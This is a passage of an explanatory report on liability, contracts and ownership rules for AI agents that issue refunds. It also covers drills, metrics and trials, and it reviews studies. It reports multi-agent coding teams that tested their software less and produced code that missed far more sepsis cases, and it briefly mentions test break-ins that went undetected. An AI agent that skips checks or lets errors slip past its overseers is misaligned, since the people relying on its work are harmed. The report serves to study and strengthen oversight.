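The terms below would close most of the gaps in the refund case. The numbers are starting points for a negotiation.

| Term | What the retailer should ask for | Why it matters |
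|---|---|---|
| Incident notice | Notice within four hours of finding a fault that could misdirect payments, even if the cause is unknown | The agent handles about 330 refunds in four hours. |
| Access to logs | Relevant records within 24 hours of a request, kept for at least six months | The retailer can't trace an error that happened inside the platform without them. |
| Power to suspend | The right to stop the agent and its sub-agents at any time, without a penalty, and a contact who answers at night | Waiting for the vendor's agreement could cost more than the outage. |
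| Model changes | Thirty days' notice and the option to stay on the old version while testing, with same-day notice of urgent security fixes | An update can change how the agent reads a ticket although nobody at the retailer has touched it. |
| Indemnity (a promise to cover another party's loss) | The vendor covers losses from platform faults and unannounced changes. The retailer covers losses from its own instructions. | It reduces the argument over who pays when both contributed. |
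| Cap | A separate, higher cap for misdirected payments, with proof of insurance | An indemnity is worth no more than the cap and the vendor's ability to pay. |

An incident notice clause only works if someone detects the incident. Neither of the companies that Anthropic reached after its test incidents knew about the break-ins, so the retailer should keep checking a sample of refunds itself. The notice period should also start when the vendor first suspects a fault. Otherwise the vendor has a reason to delay notice by investigating until it is certain.

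The companies will argue most about the indemnity, because many errors have causes on both sides. In the chair case, the model misread the ticket and the retailer left account numbers out of its instructions. The contract could split such losses equally up to, say, $10,000, since working out each company's exact share would cost more than the refund. For larger losses, an independent expert with access to both companies' logs could decide the split.

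A mid-sized retailer may get these terms from a platform vendor that wants its business, but it is unlikely to get a large model developer to change its contract. The AI Act allows the EU's AI Office to publish free, voluntary template terms for contracts between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers. These wouldn't be written for refunds, but a small company could borrow from them. Without contractual protection, the retailer can still reduce its exposure by lowering the agent's payment limit.

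### Deployers, developers or both

The first argument for making deployers liable is that they control how the agent is used. The retailer decided to use an agent for refunds, wrote its instructions and connected it to a payment tool. It also knows its own business and profits from the savings. If the retailer is liable, customers know whom to sue without having to work out which of several suppliers was at fault.

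Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, defends a version of this view using promise theory, which models how independent parties cooperate. The theory's central rule is that nobody can make promises on another's behalf. Burgess derives from this rule a "downstream principle" that whoever receives something chooses whether to use it and is responsible for that choice. Even if a model's output is bad, the company that built the agent around the model decided to act on that output, and the agent's owner has ultimate responsibility.

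That is a good reply to a retailer that blames the model for everything. But being free to refuse an output isn't much use without the information to see that it is wrong. The principle also applies beyond the deployer to the payment tool and the bank, which are further downstream and accepted the account number too. Burgess allows that blame might shift if some of those involved operated under negligent policies, which raises again most of the questions a court would ask anyway.

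Others want developers to bear more of the burden. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, argues for changes that would make AI companies answer for how their systems behave. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also sees gaps in the law that are especially important for model developers. A developer can fix a flaw once for thousands of deployers, who can't inspect the model and have little power to change the developer's terms. The developer may also be the only party able to pay for a very large loss. But a developer doesn't know that one retailer's payment tool never compares names. If it had to pay for every such mistake, it might raise prices for careful customers or refuse to let its model handle payments at all.

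A standard test of negligence helps to show why liability for only one of them works badly. In a 1947 American case about a drifting barge, Judge Learned Hand suggested that a party is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

Cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss

Suppose an agent misdirects two refunds a day, averaging 400 dollars each, and the retailer never recovers the money. The retailer's expected loss is 292,000 dollars a year, so a name check that costs 30,000 dollars a year and stops nine errors in ten is worth buying. Suppose also that the developer could halve the errors for all 500 retailers using its model by spending 2 million dollars on better training. Even if every retailer already had the name check, the training would save them a combined 7.3 million dollars or so a year.

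Both precautions are worthwhile, whichever is taken first. But if only the developer pays for errors, the retailer has no financial reason to add the name check. If only the retailer pays, the developer has no direct reason to improve the model, though it might still do so to keep customers. The numbers are invented, and real companies would struggle to estimate them, but the conclusion holds whenever each side can cheaply prevent errors that the other would miss.

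If companies share liability, their lawyers could easily spend more than $4,800 arguing about percentages. Sharing liability can also recreate the problem of the double alerts in Houston, with each company assuming that the other will catch the mistake. The customer should therefore deal with one company, which for the refund should be the retailer. The retailer should pay at once, then recover a share from the vendor or developer if their fault contributed.

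This only gives developers a reason to be careful if the retailer can recover that share. A cap of one year's fees may be reasonable for an outage, when the retailer can process refunds by hand. It is harder to defend when the vendor knew that its model took account numbers from pasted emails and didn't tell anyone. Legislators could make caps unenforceable for known faults that a vendor failed to disclose. This rule would be much narrower than making developers liable for everything their models do, and the retailer would still have to pay for its own failure to check the name.

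## Testing whether the ownership rules work

The retailer now has an ownership table, a handoff record and an escalation ladder, but these could still fail the first time a payment goes wrong at night. Drills can expose the gaps while they are easy to fix. The retailer should run these drills in a test system before launch, then repeat them every few months and after any reorganisation.

### Drills

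The simplest drill is to pick a past action at random and time how long it takes to reach its owner. The tester should draw the action from the payment tool's log, because a sample from the ownership table would miss any action the table leaves out. The timing ends when someone who can stop the agent answers, and the tester then asks that person to stop a test copy of the agent.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats inconsistent answers about responsibility as a sign that staff don't share one understanding of it. The tester should therefore ask support and finance separately who owns each action. Sixty actions, including some from nights and weekends, are enough for a first look. If all 60 have one reachable owner, the true failure rate is probably below 5 per cent, using the rule of thumb that the upper limit is three divided by the number of cases.

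To test what happens when an owner is away or has left, the retailer can mark the payments manager as absent and send a test refund that needs her decision. The refund should reach the duty accountant, who should be able to hold it. If the retailer marks her as having resigned, the refund should go to the finance director instead. Both cases are worth testing because holidays and resignations often go through different software. She should also be out of reach during the drill, or colleagues will just ask her in person.

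Reid and colleagues recommend planting known errors among the cases awaiting approval and counting how many the reviewers catch. The retailer could plant a refund to an account number taken from a pasted email. The payment tool must block that payment even if the reviewer approves it. Reviewers can be told that errors will be planted, but not when.

Reviewers should face test cases at their normal workload, because the share of errors they catch depends heavily on effort. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked drafts that each contained one wrong figure, with a limit on how many lines it could look up in the original accounts. It caught no errors without lookups, 32 per cent with one, 48 per cent with three and all of them with nine. A drill on a quiet afternoon would similarly overstate how well a reviewer performs with a usual load of 100 cases a day.

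The choice of planted errors also affects the catch rate. When Dissanayake and colleagues had people check a coding agent's work, participants fixed the hidden fault in 8 per cent of attempts at one task and 75 per cent at another. They fixed 28 per cent of hidden faults in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing how their earlier work had turned out. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but the result is a good reason to show reviewers what they missed. It also means a rising catch rate could come from reviewers learning to recognise planted cases.

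Reid and colleagues also suggest giving reviewers the records of a completed task and asking what happened, why, on what evidence, and where somebody could have stepped in. The retailer can check the answers if it uses a test refund whose true path it knows. This drill shows whether a person can find the whole chain in the log, whereas the attribution measures described earlier show only whether the log contains it. The tester should note how long the reviewer took, which handoffs they missed and how confident they were.

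The retailer should also break a tool at a handoff, only in its test system, and watch what the agents do. Engineers call this chaos engineering. According to *ReliabilityBench* (2026), it began at Netflix, which deliberately caused failures in its live systems to see whether they would keep working.

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) describes how network engineers test for lost, delayed, duplicated and corrupted messages. A tester can create the same faults in a refund handoff, so that finance's acceptance never arrives, arrives late, arrives twice or arrives with a different amount. The tester then checks who owns the refund and whether any money has moved. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes software that inserts faults at handoffs and tool calls and labels them in the log, which should prevent anyone from later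 mistaking them for real failures.

Switching a tool off is an easier test than making it return bad data. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent set-ups with twelve kinds of fault. The agents passed 92 per cent of tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but just under half of those in which it returned bad data. They used models such as GPT-4.1 mini, which are well behind the best of late 2026, so newer agents may do better. The retailer should still run both kinds of test on its payment tool, making it return an error message in one and a plausible wrong answer, such as another customer's name, in the other.

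### What to measure

Six measures cover most of what the retailer needs to know. Any of them can mislead if a team's bonus depends on it.

| Measure | Formula | How a team could game it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ownership | Actions with exactly one owner ÷ all actions sampled | Name an owner who can't stop anything | Ask the owner to stop a test action |
| Time to reach an owner | Median minutes from the first call to a reply from somebody who can stop the action | Send automatic replies, or leave out calls that nobody answered | Count only replies from people, and report the share of calls without one |
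| Timely acceptance | Handoffs accepted before the deadline ÷ all handoffs offered | Accept everything unread, or cancel late offers and make new ones | Time each case from its first offer, and plant errors among the handoffs |
| Planted errors caught | Planted errors stopped ÷ all planted errors | Plant easy errors, or reject nearly everything | Let another team choose the errors, and count the good cases rejected |
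| Harm per 1,000 handoffs | 1,000 × harmful errors ÷ handoffs | Stop looking for errors, or split one handoff into two | Search by a fixed method, and report harm per 1,000 tasks as well |
| Added delay per task | Average minutes per task with the rules − average minutes without them | Leave out unfinished tasks | Include open tasks at their current age |

Small changes in these numbers are often due to chance. For example, if reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 67 to 89 per cent.

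The table leaves out the number of escalations because it can change while customers' experience stays much the same. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports a live trial of a redesigned conversational assistant. Replies that routed a user to a person at the user's request fell from 5.60 to 3.08 per cent of all replies, but the rate at which conversations actually passed to people fell only from 8.56 to 8.20 per cent.

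The retailer should always report harm and delay together, because a payments manager could avoid almost all wrong payments by holding every refund, or almost all delay by approving everything. Suppose the ownership rules prevent 1.5 wrong payments per 1,000 handoffs, at an average of 400 dollars each, and add four minutes to every refund. Over 1,000 refunds, the retailer avoids losing 600 dollars, and its customers wait a combined 67 hours longer. That's probably a good trade, since few people notice four minutes, but a delay of four hours per refund would be much harder to defend.

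An average can also hide long delays for a few customers. An extra four minutes on average across 2,000 refunds could mean that 40 customers each wait an extra three hours and 20 minutes while everybody else waits no longer than before. The retailer should report the delay for held refunds separately.

### A trial with staggered dates

Drills can show that the rules operate as intended, but not that they reduce harm. Comparing errors before and after the launch would have the same weakness as the nine-hospital I-PASS study, because changes in models, staff and customers over the same months could also affect the number of errors.

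A company with many departments can introduce the rules on different dates and choose the order by lot. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. With three groups of departments, it might look like this:

| Group | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–8 | Weeks 9–12 | Weeks 13–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Old rules | Changeover | New rules | New rules | New rules |
| B | Old rules | Old rules | Changeover | New rules | New rules |
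| C | Old rules | Old rules | Old rules | Changeover | New rules |

The analysis leaves out the changeover weeks, when staff are still learning. In weeks 9 to 12, group A works under the new rules while group C keeps the old ones, so anything that affects the whole company in those weeks affects both groups.

The company has to count errors in the same way under both sets of rules. Better records make errors easier to find, so a successful rule could appear to increase them. The company should therefore look for errors using evidence that exists under both sets of rules, such as complaints, returned payments and mismatches between orders and bank statements. Software can pick out suspicious cases by fixed criteria. Assessors then decide which ones were harmful errors, working from files without dates, owners' names or handoff records so that they can't tell which rules applied.

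Hemming and Taljaard (2020) point out in *Reflection on modern methods* that, under this design, observations under the old rules come, on average, from earlier dates, so the analysis must separate the effect of the rules from changes over time. That is especially difficult with few, dissimilar departments. With AI agents, a model update could bias the comparison. If a better model arrives in week 10, most of the handoffs under the new rules will benefit from it, and most of those under the old rules won't. The company should keep the same model version throughout the test if its vendor allows it.

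Hemming and Taljaard generally prefer a parallel trial where it is feasible. In a parallel trial, half the departments get the rules at once and the others wait until the end. Staggered start dates make more sense if the company can train only a few departments at a time, or if managers won't take part without a guarantee of getting the rules during the trial.

### How many handoffs a trial needs

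Suppose 5 in every 1,000 handoffs lead to a harmful error, and the company hopes to reduce this to 3.5. That is a 30 per cent fall, the same proportion as the fall in preventable harm in the nine-hospital study. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give a standard formula for comparing two such rates. Without its allowance for clustering, it is:

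Handoffs per period = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.005 and p₂ is 0.0035. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, so the trial would wrongly find a difference one time in 20 if the rules did nothing. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent, which is the chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The trial therefore needs about 29,500 handoffs under the old rules and another 29,500 under the new ones. The company would expect to find about 148 harmful errors in the first set and 103 in the second.

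The retailer would reach 29,500 handoffs in 15 days if each of its 2,000 daily refunds counts as one. If only the 40 refunds a day that go to the payments manager count, it would need about two years for each period.

Clustering raises the number. Handoffs within one department share staff, habits and software, so each additional one adds less information than a handoff from somewhere else. To allow for this, Rutterford and colleagues multiply the sample by a design effect:

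Design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

In this formula, n is the number of handoffs per department and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between departments. If departments' error rates typically differ from the average by about 1 per 1,000, ρ is about 0.0002. With 5,000 handoffs per department, the design effect is 2, and the trial needs 59,000 handoffs, or 12 departments, on each side. Rutterford and colleagues don't recommend relying on ρ when the outcome is very rare. Their alternative formula, which uses the relative spread between departments, gives 13 departments per side.

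Running the trial for longer can't fully make up for having too few departments. At this value of ρ, a parallel trial with fewer than six departments on each side would never reach 80 per cent power, however many handoffs it counted. A staggered trial may need fewer departments because it also compares each one with itself. However, it has to allow for changes over time and needs its own calculation. The retailer's two departments are too few for either design, so it would have to run the trial with other companies.

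### What researchers have tested so far

No research preprint up to early December 2026 appears to report a controlled study comparing ownership or escalation rules for AI agents at work in a real organisation. The nearest experiments measure something else or take place in simulations.

*Don't blame me* (2026) examined how responsible people feel when they oversee an automated system. The number of actions available to overseers affected how responsible they felt, but the results for two, four and six actions didn't differ significantly. This is relevant to whether an overseer with only one available action will feel like an owner, but it doesn't show whether feeling responsible reduces errors.

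*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested ownership rules directly, but the owners were agents. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to 1,000 dollars per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose. In some runs a single agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases the software caught was 59 percentage points lower when teams wrote it than when a single agent did.

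Srinivasan and colleagues then changed who was responsible for safety. Making one coding agent the safety lead, with authority to change any file, increased the share of cases caught. The average increase across five models was 26 percentage points, about the same as from using a single agent. Telling every agent that it was responsible for safety didn't close the gap, and neither did requiring agents to escalate concerns to the manager. Agents in teams tested the finished software less often, so they less often discovered that it was missing patients. The escalation rule may have done so little because agents can't escalate a problem they haven't noticed.

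This is the best available evidence for giving one owner real power rather than sharing responsibility, and it fits what happened with the double alerts in Houston. But it has limits. Catching more cases almost inevitably cost more. The safety lead's effect varied between models, all of which came from Anthropic. In a second task, recommending news articles, a lead alone helped inconsistently. The most reliable arrangement combined a lead with a written safety specification.

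*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment in a real workplace. In August 2024, the Chinese company Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of 647 customer-service workers to supervise an AI agent that handled some of their standard chats. One designated worker remained responsible for each of those chats. The chats became 17 per cent shorter, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. The experiment randomised the use of the agent but not the rules for supervising it, so it can't show the effect of making one worker responsible for each chat.

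Wang and colleagues also compared escalated chats with similar ones that people had handled from the start. When monitoring software passed a chat to a worker because the agent couldn't solve the problem, the chat took 19 per cent longer but its quality did not drop. When the software escalated because the customer was frustrated, the chat took 41 per cent longer, the rating was 0.93 points lower, and the customer was 6 percentage points more likely to return with the same problem. The delay and the drop in ratings were smaller when workers stepped in on their own judgement, at 9.5 per cent and 0.52 points.

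Wang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to timing, since the software usually detected frustration late in the chat. That's plausible, but customers in the frustrated group were already unhappy, so matching their chats with otherwise similar ones may exaggerate the harm. Alibaba could have tested the explanation by randomly assigning some workers to take over at the first sign of trouble and others to wait until the software detected frustration.
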